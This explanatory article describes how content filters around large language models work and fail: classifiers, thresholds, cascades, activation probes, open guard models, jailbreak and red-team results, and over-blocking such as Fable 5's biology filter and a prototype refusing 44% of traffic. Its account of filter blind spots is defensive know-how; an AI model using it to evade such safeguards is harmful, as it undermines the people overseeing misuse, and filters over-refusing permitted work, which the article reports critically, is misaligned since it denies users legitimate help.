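# Content filters around large language models: how they work, how they fail, and what regulators can inspect

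## What is a content filter, and where does it sit?

A content filter is software, separate from a large language model, that checks the text going into the model, the text coming out of it, or both. If the text falls into a category the filter's operator prohibits, the filter can block it, send the request to a different model, or flag the exchange for later review. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, run filters around the models they sell access to, and Microsoft does the same on its cloud service, Azure.

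The filter is a separate program, so a company can tighten or loosen it without retraining the model, and a person who gets hold of the model does not automatically get the filter.

### How a model writes

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds, so a filter can begin checking the reply long before it is complete.

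The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that anyone may download. The larger has 116.8 billion weights, which fill a file of about 61 gibibytes, and it picks each token from a vocabulary of 201,088. The smaller has 20.9 billion weights and can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

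The model is the set of weights. A person typing in a chat window is using a deployed system, which combines the weights with filters, standing instructions, account rules and an interface. OpenAI's document titles reflect this distinction. It used "model card" for its two downloadable models because other people would build the systems around them. The document for the flagship it hosts itself is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

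### One request, from account to archive

Providers differ, and not all of them take every step, but a request to a hosted model in 2026 runs roughly as follows.

The provider looks at the account before it looks at the text. OpenAI runs programmes for vetted security researchers and life-science organisations, who get a more permissive configuration for their field. Accounts it rates as higher risk get a stricter one, in which Astra declines most "dual-use" security work (tasks that serve attackers and defenders alike) that it would do for anybody else. Anthropic also considers what it calls account trust signals, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Two people can therefore send the same words to the same model and get different results.

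The next step is the input check. The input usually includes earlier turns, stored memory, uploaded files and search results as well as the user's last message. The filters on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic launched in June 2026, cover all of it. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a web page the model fetched can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing objectionable.

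The check normally relies on a classifier, a model that scores how well a text fits a category such as "harmful". Engineers train it on many examples of texts that belong to the category and texts that do not. The operator then sets a threshold, the score above which the filter acts. With a threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter lets through a question that scores 0.75 and stops one that scores 0.85. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.7, the filter stops both.

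If the first question was an innocent one about vaccines, blocking it is a false positive, which means the filter blocks permitted text. A false negative is prohibited text that the filter lets through. In its guidance, Google tells application developers to expect both kinds of error and to use the threshold to trade one against the other. No threshold removes both if the classifier is imperfect.

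According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the classifiers in Azure's filter rate text for hate, sex, violence and self-harm on four severity levels, from "safe" to "high". If a prompt reaches a level the filter is set to block, the customer's software receives an error message instead of a reply.

A prompt that passes goes to the main model, which may still decline it. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and this training changes the model's weights. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same inputs. To test refusals alone, OpenAI also ran a fixed set of hostile prompts about cybersecurity without the production filters. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI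 had attacker models write those prompts specifically to beat earlier models.

Prompts of that sort are called jailbreaks. The figures above use the word in its narrow sense, for prompts that get past a model's refusal training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, applies it more widely, to any prompting strategy that gets past a system's safeguards, including filters. The wider sense is the useful one for a deployed system, but a percentage from one kind of test is weak evidence about the other. A jailbreak is universal if it works on most of the prohibited requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. Companies look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, which means authorising people or other models to attack the system and report what gets through. The last system built for *Constitutional Classifiers++* went through more than 1,700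 hours of red-teaming by people.

An output check runs as the model writes. It can catch harmful answers to requests that look harmless, including requests the user disguised on purpose. The filter that Cunningham and colleagues describe scores the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens as they appear, each time together with the prompt. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI instead uses small classifiers to monitor the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. If the activations suggest that harmful text is coming, the stream to the user pauses while a second check examines the content, then resumes or ends. On Azure, Microsoft sends each segment to the user as soon as it is complete and stops when the filter detects something.

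A filter that works during streaming may block a reply after part of it is already on the user's screen. Such interruptions began with the Claude 4 models, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. If no other model takes over, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to treat the partial reply as incomplete and discard it.

What happens after a filter acts depends on the provider and the category. The simplest response is to block, and another is fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was sending Fable 5's blocked biology questions to Claude Opus 5 and its blocked requests about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8. Users of Claude's own apps see a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. There is no recommended substitute for requests that try to extract the model's private reasoning. To deter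 people from probing the filters at scale, Anthropic bills for some refusals, including refusals of these requests, even when the model has written nothing.

Companies that use Claude through its programming interface (API) have to set up fallback to a second model themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that there is no account-wide switch, so every request has to include the setting. A "retry" button that builds its own requests can silently leave it out. When fallback works in the middle of a stream, the second model continues from where the first stopped, so a single answer can contain text from both models.

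OpenAI also uses the filter's verdicts to decide how to treat an account. It escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. It may then monitor the account more closely, apply a stricter configuration, invite the account holder to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. A business with many customers can attach an identifier to each customer's traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one customer without cutting off the whole application.

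The last stage is the review of stored conversations, which happens too late to stop a reply but can end an abusive operation. Anthropic argues that some abuse, such as state espionage or a data-extortion campaign, becomes visible only across many requests. According to Microsoft's *azure open ai content filtering*, Azure's abuse monitoring also considers how often and how severely a customer's traffic triggers the classifiers.

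It also requires someone to store the messages. Anthropic at first required prompts and replies for Fable 5 and its related models to be kept for at least 30 days, even for business customers who normally have a no-storage agreement. Its staff could read them only through controlled, logged access. Businesses objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after the launch, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. By then, OpenAI had announced a system for checking safety without storing customers' text.

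Content filters are different from monitors that watch for a model's own unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats these monitors separately from its protections against misuse.

### Three ways to get a "no"

A refusal may come from the filter, the model's refusal training or the system prompt, and the three are easy to confuse.

The system prompt is text that the operator places ahead of the conversation, such as an instruction to discuss only the operator's products. The model processes it with the same weights as the rest of its input, and follows it only to the extent that it was trained to. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to rank the system's instructions above the application developer's, and the developer's above the user's, when they conflict. This ranking is learned behavior, and a clever prompt can sometimes override it.

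Refusal training also produces learned behavior, but the developer builds that behavior into the model's weights, so it is copied along with them and changing it requires more training. The filter runs outside the main model, so persuading the model to cooperate does not by itself get a user past the filter, although the same wording may work on both.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a classifier blocked an exchange or the model itself refused. Bricken and colleagues explain that on Anthropic's interface both return the stop reason "refusal", so a simple count of refusals includes both. A further field names the category of the classifier that acted, but it can be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal for refusals that fit none of its named categories.

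### Who runs the filter

The filters around a model may belong to its developer, to another company, or to several parties at once. Anthropic's classifiers still apply when a customer rents Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The AWS documentation describes the same refusals with the same categories. At launch, the automatic fallback was not available on Bedrock, so customers had to set up a substitute in their own software. Microsoft puts its own filter around the models it sells directly on Azure and lets customers change the default thresholds.

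A person who downloads gpt-oss receives a file of weights and some code to run it, but not OpenAI's hosted classifiers. Those are separate programs, with their own weights, that run on OpenAI's servers, and a request typed into a model on a laptop never reaches those servers. OpenAI tells developers that some of them will have to add safeguards to match those built into its hosted products.

The download does include the refusal training, but the new owner can train it away, and OpenAI concedes that it could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. Before the release, OpenAI therefore simulated an attack by retraining the larger model for biological and cyber misuse. Its internal safety group concluded that even this version stayed below the company's "High" level of dangerous capability. The case for releasing the weights thus rested on the limits of the model's capabilities, since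 OpenAI could not rely on a filter.

An owner can also download a filter, but nothing requires them to use it. For example, Google's ShieldGemma is a family of open-weight classifiers that check prompts, replies or both, in sizes from 2 to 27 billion weights.

| Who operates the filter | What they control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Categories, thresholds, fallback and account penalties on the service it hosts | Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 |
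| Cloud host | A filter around the models it rents out, its default settings, and monitoring of customers | Microsoft's filter on Azure |
| Application builder | The system prompt, any extra filters, the host's settings where the host allows changes, and what users see after a block | A shop's chatbot that adds a moderation service |
| Device owner | Everything on the machine, including whether any filter runs | gpt-oss-20b on a laptop, with or without ShieldGemma |

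### A short history

Content filters are older than chatbots. Operators of forums and chat rooms began with lists of forbidden words, which take little computing power and are easy to inspect but ignore context. Next came toxicity scorers, the best known of which is Perspective API. Google's Jigsaw unit opened it to outside developers in 2017, and it estimates how likely a comment is to be toxic, threatening or insulting. Google acknowledges that an early version gave higher toxicity scores to comments that mentioned certain identity groups. This is a known risk when words like "gay" or "muslim" appear mostly in abusive examples in the training data. Cloud companies also sold moderation as a hosted service that scored a website's text for a list of harm categories. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned to judge both the prompts and the replies of other language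 models against a written list of hazards. Google followed in 2024 with ShieldGemma, built on its own Gemma 2 model. By then filters were often language models themselves, so they could take context into account but also had some of the weaknesses of language models.

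## How does a filter decide what to block?

A company that wants to stop its model from helping with chemical weapons starts with a written policy. Engineers turn the policy's rules into examples, train a classifier on them to score each text, and set the threshold score for blocking.

### From written rules to a threshold

Anthropic calls its version of this process constitutional. Engineers generate the classifier's training data from a constitution, a document in ordinary language that lists what users may and may not obtain. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 but keeps its classifiers' weights private. The company Astroware AI built an open version, which it describes in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026).

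Developers first write a set of rules, or constitution. Cunningham and colleagues' constitution covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Astroware's is much broader, with 46 policies (29 on harmful content, 17 on harmless content) divided into 2,940 subcategories. By Astroware's count, earlier open filters had roughly 9 to 14 categories. A category as wide as "cybersecurity" is hard to train on because it includes requests from both criminals who want to exploit a flaw and engineers who have to patch it.

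Next, a language model writes examples for each subcategory. For every kind of harmful request, Astroware also generated harmless counterparts that keep the topic and vocabulary but change the purpose. For instance, a nurse's question about overdose thresholds shares most of its words with a poisoner's. Astroware added a third group of ordinary, clearly harmless requests. Of the 1,259,451 prompts in the final collection, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless counterparts, and 17% are ordinary.

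The examples should include both safe and unsafe texts. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Astroware's follow-up for checking replies, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but the classifier's recall (the share of harmful texts it catches) fell by 17 percentage points because it had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

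Synthetic prompts tend to be tidier and more alike than what people type, so a classifier can do well on synthetic tests and worse on real traffic. Astroware tries to reduce this gap by imitating the style of real conversations. It also generates harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages, so that the classifier does not learn to treat a foreign language as a sign of harm.

Engineers then take an existing language model and adjust its weights until its scores match the labels. Anthropic started from Claude Haiku 3.5 and later Haiku 4.5, two of its smaller models. For HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues started from an open Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights. The main training run took 4.6 hours on two H100 chips, so a company that already has the data can rebuild a filter of that size in an afternoon.

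The last step is to calibrate the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues scored conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and set the threshold so that the filter would refuse the highest-scoring 0.1%. This method sets the refusal rate for ordinary users first, and the detection rate follows from that choice. Engineers can also compare two classifiers fairly by giving them the same flag rate and seeing which one stops more attacks. The rate on live traffic can still differ, because a provider's customers do not ask the same things as WildChat's users.

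Two of these choices, what the constitution allows and prohibits and how many ordinary users the company is willing to interrupt, are matters of policy more than engineering.

### Open guard models

Developers can download a classifier, called a "guard model", instead of building one. Guard models differ mainly in where the policy is specified. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard learned a fixed set of categories in training. Qwen3Guard, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe, and has a strict and a loose mode.

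OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a policy that the operator writes and supplies at run time. A games company that wants to allow fictional violence can edit its policy, whereas with a fixed-category model it would have to retrain the model or accept the developer's definition of violence. The drawbacks are that the model has to process the policy as well as the text, and that a badly written policy will produce bad decisions.

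Lenin and colleagues compare the main open models on six English tests of whether a reply is harmful. They report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful). A perfect classifier scores 100.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Policy | What it scores | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 27 | Fixed | Complete reply | 65.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | Fixed | Complete reply | 68.9 |
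| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | Supplied at run time | Complete reply | 80.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 | Fixed | Every token | 81.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | Fixed | Complete reply | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | Fixed | Every token | 83.6 |

The ranking deserves some caution. Astroware took its rivals' scores from other developers' reports, including Qwen3Guard's own. It also used HaloGuard 2.0's mistakes on the same six tests to generate new training examples. The company removed exact copies and near-duplicates of the test items, but the model still had an advantage over the others. Even so, it beat the best competitor on only two of the six tests and trailed on the other four by 3.6 to 9.3 points.

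The averages also hide how much a filter's score depends on each test's definition of harm. Llama Guard 4 scores 88.9 on one test and 42.5 on another. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their model, they attributed 19.4% to wrong labels in the tests and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors in both groups. They were assessing their own model, but the problem is real. A low score can mean that a filter works badly or that it enforces different rules from the test's. For a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, the score also depends on the policy text the testers supplied.

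### Judging a reply before it is finished

Most guard models need the complete reply before they can check it. A provider that wants to stream text must therefore either hold the reply back until the check is done or check it after the user has seen it. Lenin and colleagues built HaloGuard 2.0 to give a verdict after every token.

Judging a reply while it is being generated is harder than judging a finished text, because the beginning of a reply is often ambiguous. A sentence that starts to explain how a compound is made could lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a usable procedure. A streaming filter can therefore also stop a reply that would have stayed harmless, or stop a harmful one after the user has already seen the important part.

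An ordinary guard model generates its verdict as a word, such as "unsafe". Repeating that after every token would take a lot of computation. HaloGuard 2.0 instead has a linear head, a small calculation attached to the end of the language model. At each token, the model's final layer produces a hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the text so far. The head multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up, once for "safe" and once for "unsafe", then converts the two totals into probabilities that sum to 1.

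The model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at token 50 of the reply depends only on the prompt and the first 50 tokens of the reply. One pass through a reply therefore yields a separate verdict for every prefix (the first token, the first two, and so on). The filter keeps the results for earlier tokens, so when a new token arrives, it only has to process that one.

A simple rule turns the probabilities into a decision. The filter stops the reply if any token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. If the scores are 0.20, 0.74, 0.55, 0.72 and 0.81, the filter stops the reply at the fifth token, because the fourth and fifth scores are both above 0.70. The 0.74 doesn't trigger the filter because the next score is below 0.70. Later scores can't reverse the decision.

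To train the head, Lenin and colleagues needed a label for every token. They marked the "onset" of each harmful reply, the first character of the passage that makes it harmful, and labelled tokens before it safe and the rest unsafe. Tokens within 16 places of a change from safe to unsafe count three to five times as much in training, because they determine when the filter acts.

The first version still learned to rely too much on the prompt. Only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe replies in its training data contained any safe text before the harm began, so the classifier could get most answers right from the prompt alone. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The classifier labeled both replies correctly in only 13.9% of the pairs.

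Their first attempt at a fix raised that figure to 88%, but the average F1 on the six tests rose by only 0.16 points. The safe and unsafe replies in the new data came from different language models, and the team suspects that the classifier had partly learned to tell the two models' writing styles apart. They then generated both replies in each pair with the same model and made about half of the unsafe replies start harmlessly. Finally, they averaged the weights of the original and the corrected classifier. The average F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

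HaloGuard 2.0 scores each token while the main model computes the next, so it delays the user only if its step takes longer than the main model's. On one H100 chip, it takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one new token for each of 64 simultaneous replies, an average of 0.37 milliseconds per token.

### Exchange classifiers, cascades and probes

HaloGuard 2.0 scores a reply together with its prompt. Anthropic's earlier system scored them separately, with one classifier for the prompt and a smaller one for the reply. A classifier that scores a reply without the prompt can miss harmful content in coded language, because the prompt may be where the code was set up.

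Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to one classifier for the whole exchange, which they call an exchange classifier. The existing prompt classifier worked well in this role without special training. Red-teamers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the new arrangement used 50% more computing power because a larger model now had to process the replies too.

#### The cascade

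Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision.

If running the larger classifier on all traffic takes one unit of compute, Anthropic's small classifier takes about 0.33 units to process the same traffic. It passes about 10% of that traffic to the larger classifier, which adds 0.10 units. The small classifier therefore accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43 units used, or 77%, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report.

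The small classifier can be oversensitive, since the larger one can clear a harmless conversation without the user noticing that it was flagged. The small classifier's misses are more serious, because the larger one never receives the exchanges it lets through. Anthropic set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its own red-teaming examples.

The cascade system needed 5.4 times less computing power than the single exchange classifier. Only part of this saving comes from the cascade, because the larger classifier used a newer model and more efficient software, and on its own needed a third as much computing power as its predecessor. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, less than the 2.3 from the simple calculation above. Rounding probably explains some of the difference.

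#### The probe

Since the small classifier accounts for 77% of the cost, the obvious way to save more is to replace it with something cheaper. Anthropic used a linear probe. While the main model writes, it computes activations at every layer anyway, and the probe uses these numbers instead of processing the text again. Its basic formula is

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

- ψ (psi) is the list of activations at the current token, from all the model's layers joined end to end.
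- W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation. Wᵀψ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
- b is a learned constant that moves the total up or down.
- σ (sigma) is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 2 becomes 0.88, and a total of −2 becomes 0.12.
- p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

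Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a filter that reads 4,096 activations in each of a model's 46 layers. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A probe that acted on single tokens would raise too many false alarms, because one high score is enough to end a reply. If each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the probe, a harmless 500-token reply would have an almost 5% chance of being stopped. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average of the totals for the last 16 tokens. If 15 of those tokens have a total of −4 and one has a total of 8, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.04. The one high token alone would give a probability above 0.999. Harmful text should produce high totals for many tokens in a row, which raise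 the average. In operation, the software uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

Lenin and colleagues point out that a filter that averages over long windows can miss a harmful answer of only a few words. The usual tests hardly show this because few of their harmful replies are that short. This is why HaloGuard 2.0 can act on a single token. The risk seems smaller for Anthropic's purpose, since useful instructions for making a weapon rarely fit into three words. Designers of a general-purpose filter have less reason to assume that harmful answers are long.

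Anthropic also handled the harmless beginnings of harmful replies differently. Its training data labelled each exchange as a whole, without marking where harm began. If two replies opened with the same innocent paragraph and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token a training weight that grows exponentially with its averaged total. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless therefore count for very little, so it can score an innocent opening as innocent with little penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still counts heavily.

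On about 7,000 attempts by red-teamers to get weapons information, the probe alone did almost as well as the classifier built from Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two together did clearly better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic chose the weight for each using the test results, which usually makes a combination look better than it is, but equal weights did nearly as well.

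The final system uses the probe in both stages. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, the software adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and compares the result with the threshold. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade's calculated compute drops from 0.43 to about 0.055 units. That is nearly eight times less, close to the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

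| Anthropic's system | What runs | Computing power (earlier system = 100) | Reduction against the exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | One classifier for prompts, a smaller one for replies | 100 | – |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier on everything | 150 | – |
| Cascade | Small classifier on everything, larger one on about 10% | 27.8 | 5.4 times |
| Cascade with probe | Probe on everything, larger classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 | Over 40 times |

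Anthropic measured the last system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, using a "shadow deployment" in which the filter records its verdicts but blocks nothing. The flag rate was 0.05%.

### OpenAI's layers

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI divides its protections against misuse into three layers: refusal training, system-level classifiers and offline detection. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the details for a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the cheapest.

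On OpenAI's test of the most severe biological requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time without a classifier. OpenAI reports 99.8% for Astra.

The system-level layer is a cascade that starts with a fast topical classifier, which determines whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the text goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For Sol and Terra, some of the topical classifiers use the model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Luna has only an updated version of OpenAI's older topical classifiers. Sol and Terra also have the activation classifiers that can pause a reply partway through. OpenAI has to train activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

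Cunningham and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first stage, which uses little compute, looks for a topic, while their own looks for attempts to get past the safeguards. Detecting a topic is easier and doesn't require working out what the user intends. However, a topical classifier sends a great deal of harmless homework and laboratory work to the second stage, which uses more compute, so the filter relies more on that stage.

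OpenAI tested the whole cascade for GPT-5.6 on a set of deliberately difficult examples. The cascade caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. The miss rate on ordinary traffic may be quite different.

OpenAI also gives separate figures for the prompt and the reply. In biology, the check on prompts caught 87.7% and the check on replies 89.7%, and having both helped noticeably. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9% and 79.8%, and the overall figure of 80.6% is hardly better than the check on replies alone. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the two cybersecurity checks must miss mostly the same cases, because with independent errors they would have caught about 95% together.

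Offline detection, the third layer, works across conversations after they have taken place. For Astra, OpenAI also gave the monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk.

The basic design has changed little over several releases. OpenAI used the same safeguards for the updated versions of Sol and Luna in August 2026, and Astra still uses the cascade and the activation classifiers.

### How accurate can a probe become?

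A probe works only with the model whose activations it uses, so every new model needs a newly trained probe. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) asked whether a company can predict the new probe's accuracy before collecting the labelled examples.

Wu and Wei assembled six sets of up to a million examples each, on subjects such as harmful requests, jailbreaks and false statements. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, a request for help printing convincing banknotes is paired with one about stage money. They then trained probes on 20 open models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels.

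Error here is 1 minus the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A probe that guesses at random has an error of 0.5, and a perfect one has an error of 0.

The first finding is that larger models allow more accurate probes. With a million labels for telling true statements from false ones, the error fell from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. The results follow a power law,

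E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the size of the monitored model in billions of weights. Each doubling of the model's size multiplies the lowest achievable error by 0.86. The other families follow the same kind of curve at different rates, from 0.76 per doubling for Qwen3.5 to 0.93 for Ministral-3.

The second finding concerns the number of labels, D. More labels bring the error down from 0.5 towards the floor E(N), and larger models get there with fewer of them:

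E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

B is a constant, about 3,400 for the Qwen2.5 models on this task. For a model with 7 billion weights, the floor is about 0.10. The formula gives an error of about 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. Beyond 100,000 labels, more of the same kind barely help, and only a larger model or a different type of probe would lower the error much further. The formula's results typically differed from the Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03, and by 0.115 at most.

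The type of probe also matters. Wu and Wei compared Anthropic's design, which uses every layer and every token, with a much smaller probe that uses one layer at the last token. The smaller probe needed fewer labels to approach its own best performance, but on Qwen2.5 Anthropic's design was more accurate when labels were plentiful.

Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smaller models in a family and used them to predict the error of a larger one. The predictions were within 0.02 of the actual error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. The laws also correctly predicted whether more labels or a larger model would be the cheaper way to reach a target error in 73% of the cases where one was clearly cheaper. These predictions are accurate enough to help a safety team decide how many labels to buy.

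The AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples overall, but a filter that flags one conversation in a thousand depends on the very top of the ranking. Two probes with the same AUROC can catch quite different shares of harmful requests at that threshold, so the team cannot tell from the AUROC how many attacks the finished filter will stop. The jailbreak examples also came from 257 public templates and four standard encodings, whereas a real attacker can change tactics after each failure.

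## What do filters block by mistake?

An operator who lowers a filter's threshold to catch more prohibited text also blocks more permitted text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic prototype that put robustness first and refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. It refused too much to be deployed, so the team wrote a longer list of permitted content, retrained the classifiers and recalibrated the thresholds. The improved version, which covered the same weapons, refused about 1.74%. The red-teamers never attacked that version directly, so their result applies only to the prototype.

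For another version, which covered only chemical weapons, the team tested many pairs of thresholds, one for prompts and one for replies. They discarded pairs that blocked too much harmless text, then chose the remaining pair that caught the most jailbreaks. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations. An operator can also set a separate threshold for each kind of harm. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware tunes the filter to miss less in high-risk categories and to block less in categories where most requests are legitimate.

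### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million exchanges a day and its filter flags 0.05% of them, or 5,000. Suppose also that 10 exchanges are harmful and the filter catches 9 of them. These numbers are hypothetical, although Anthropic has measured a flag rate of 0.05%.

| Hypothetical day | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 9 | 1 | 10 |
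| Harmless exchanges | 4,991 | 9,994,999 | 9,999,990 |
| All exchanges | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 9 of the 5,000 flags are right, about 1 in 556. Yet this is a good filter by most standards. It catches 90% of the harm and wrongly blocks only one harmless exchange in about 2,000. Most of its flags are false because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by a million to one. In general,

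share of flags that are right = (share of exchanges that are harmful × share of those caught) / flag rate

which here is 0.000001 × 0.9 / 0.0005 = 0.0018, or 0.18%. For half the flags to be right, the filter would have to cut its false positives from 4,991 a day to 9.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the harm is. If there were 1,000 harmful exchanges a day and the filter caught 900 of them, 18% of the same 5,000 flags would be correct. The provider doesn't know how many harmful exchanges there are, because it can only count the ones it finds.

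Human review is a partial remedy because it is slow. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each flag, one day's flags take about 167 hours of work, and each user waits for an answer until someone reviews their flag.

By the same arithmetic, if the provider could catch the tenth harmful exchange only by setting a stricter threshold that doubled the flag rate, it would block 5,000 more exchanges to stop that one. This may well be worth it if the exchange would help somebody make a biological weapon, but it would be absurd if the exchange would only produce an insulting joke.

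### From 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic reported a 0.38% increase in refusals for its chemical-weapons filter in 2025 and a 0.05% flag rate for its newer system in January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues present the difference as a large improvement. Some of it surely is improvement, but the two figures measure different things.

Sharma and colleagues compared refusals with and without the filter in 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations, few enough for chance to matter. In their shadow deployment, Cunningham and colleagues tested a filter that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and they counted queries instead of conversations. The choice of unit alone can change the figure a good deal. For example, a filter that flags 0.05% of exchanges at random will interrupt about 0.25%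 of conversations that contain five exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues report a production refusal rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, so the final system's rate of 0.05% is a drop of about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system therefore flagged slightly more than its immediate predecessors, but it needed much less computation and had fewer serious weaknesses. Even this comparison is loose, because the systems guarded different models.

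A flag rate doesn't measure a filter's errors, because it includes correct flags and leaves out the harmful exchanges that the filter misses. A switched-off filter, for example, has a flag rate of zero. When harm is very rare, as in the hypothetical day above, the flag rate is close to the false positive rate, but it still doesn't measure misses. During an attack, the flag rate may rise because the filter is correctly catching more harmful exchanges.

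An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. If a filter flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, and all of those were among the 1% that concern biology, it would block 5% of biology exchanges. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. On launch day, Bricken and colleagues told developers that the company had tuned the safeguards "first for robustness" and that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them. The biology category covered laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which make up much of an undergraduate course. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and later to Opus 5.

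*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports tests indicating that Fable 5 could significantly help somebody trying to build a biological weapon. But a request that would help an attacker can also serve legitimate research. People who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on the toxic parts of snake venom. A capable attacker can present dangerous work as research of this sort, so the wording of a request is often weak evidence of its purpose.

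Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked internal and outside experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The new version went live in early August. In Anthropic's own testing, it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could expect Fable 5 to interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. The update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later, so for a time, which questions were blocked could depend on where a customer used the model.

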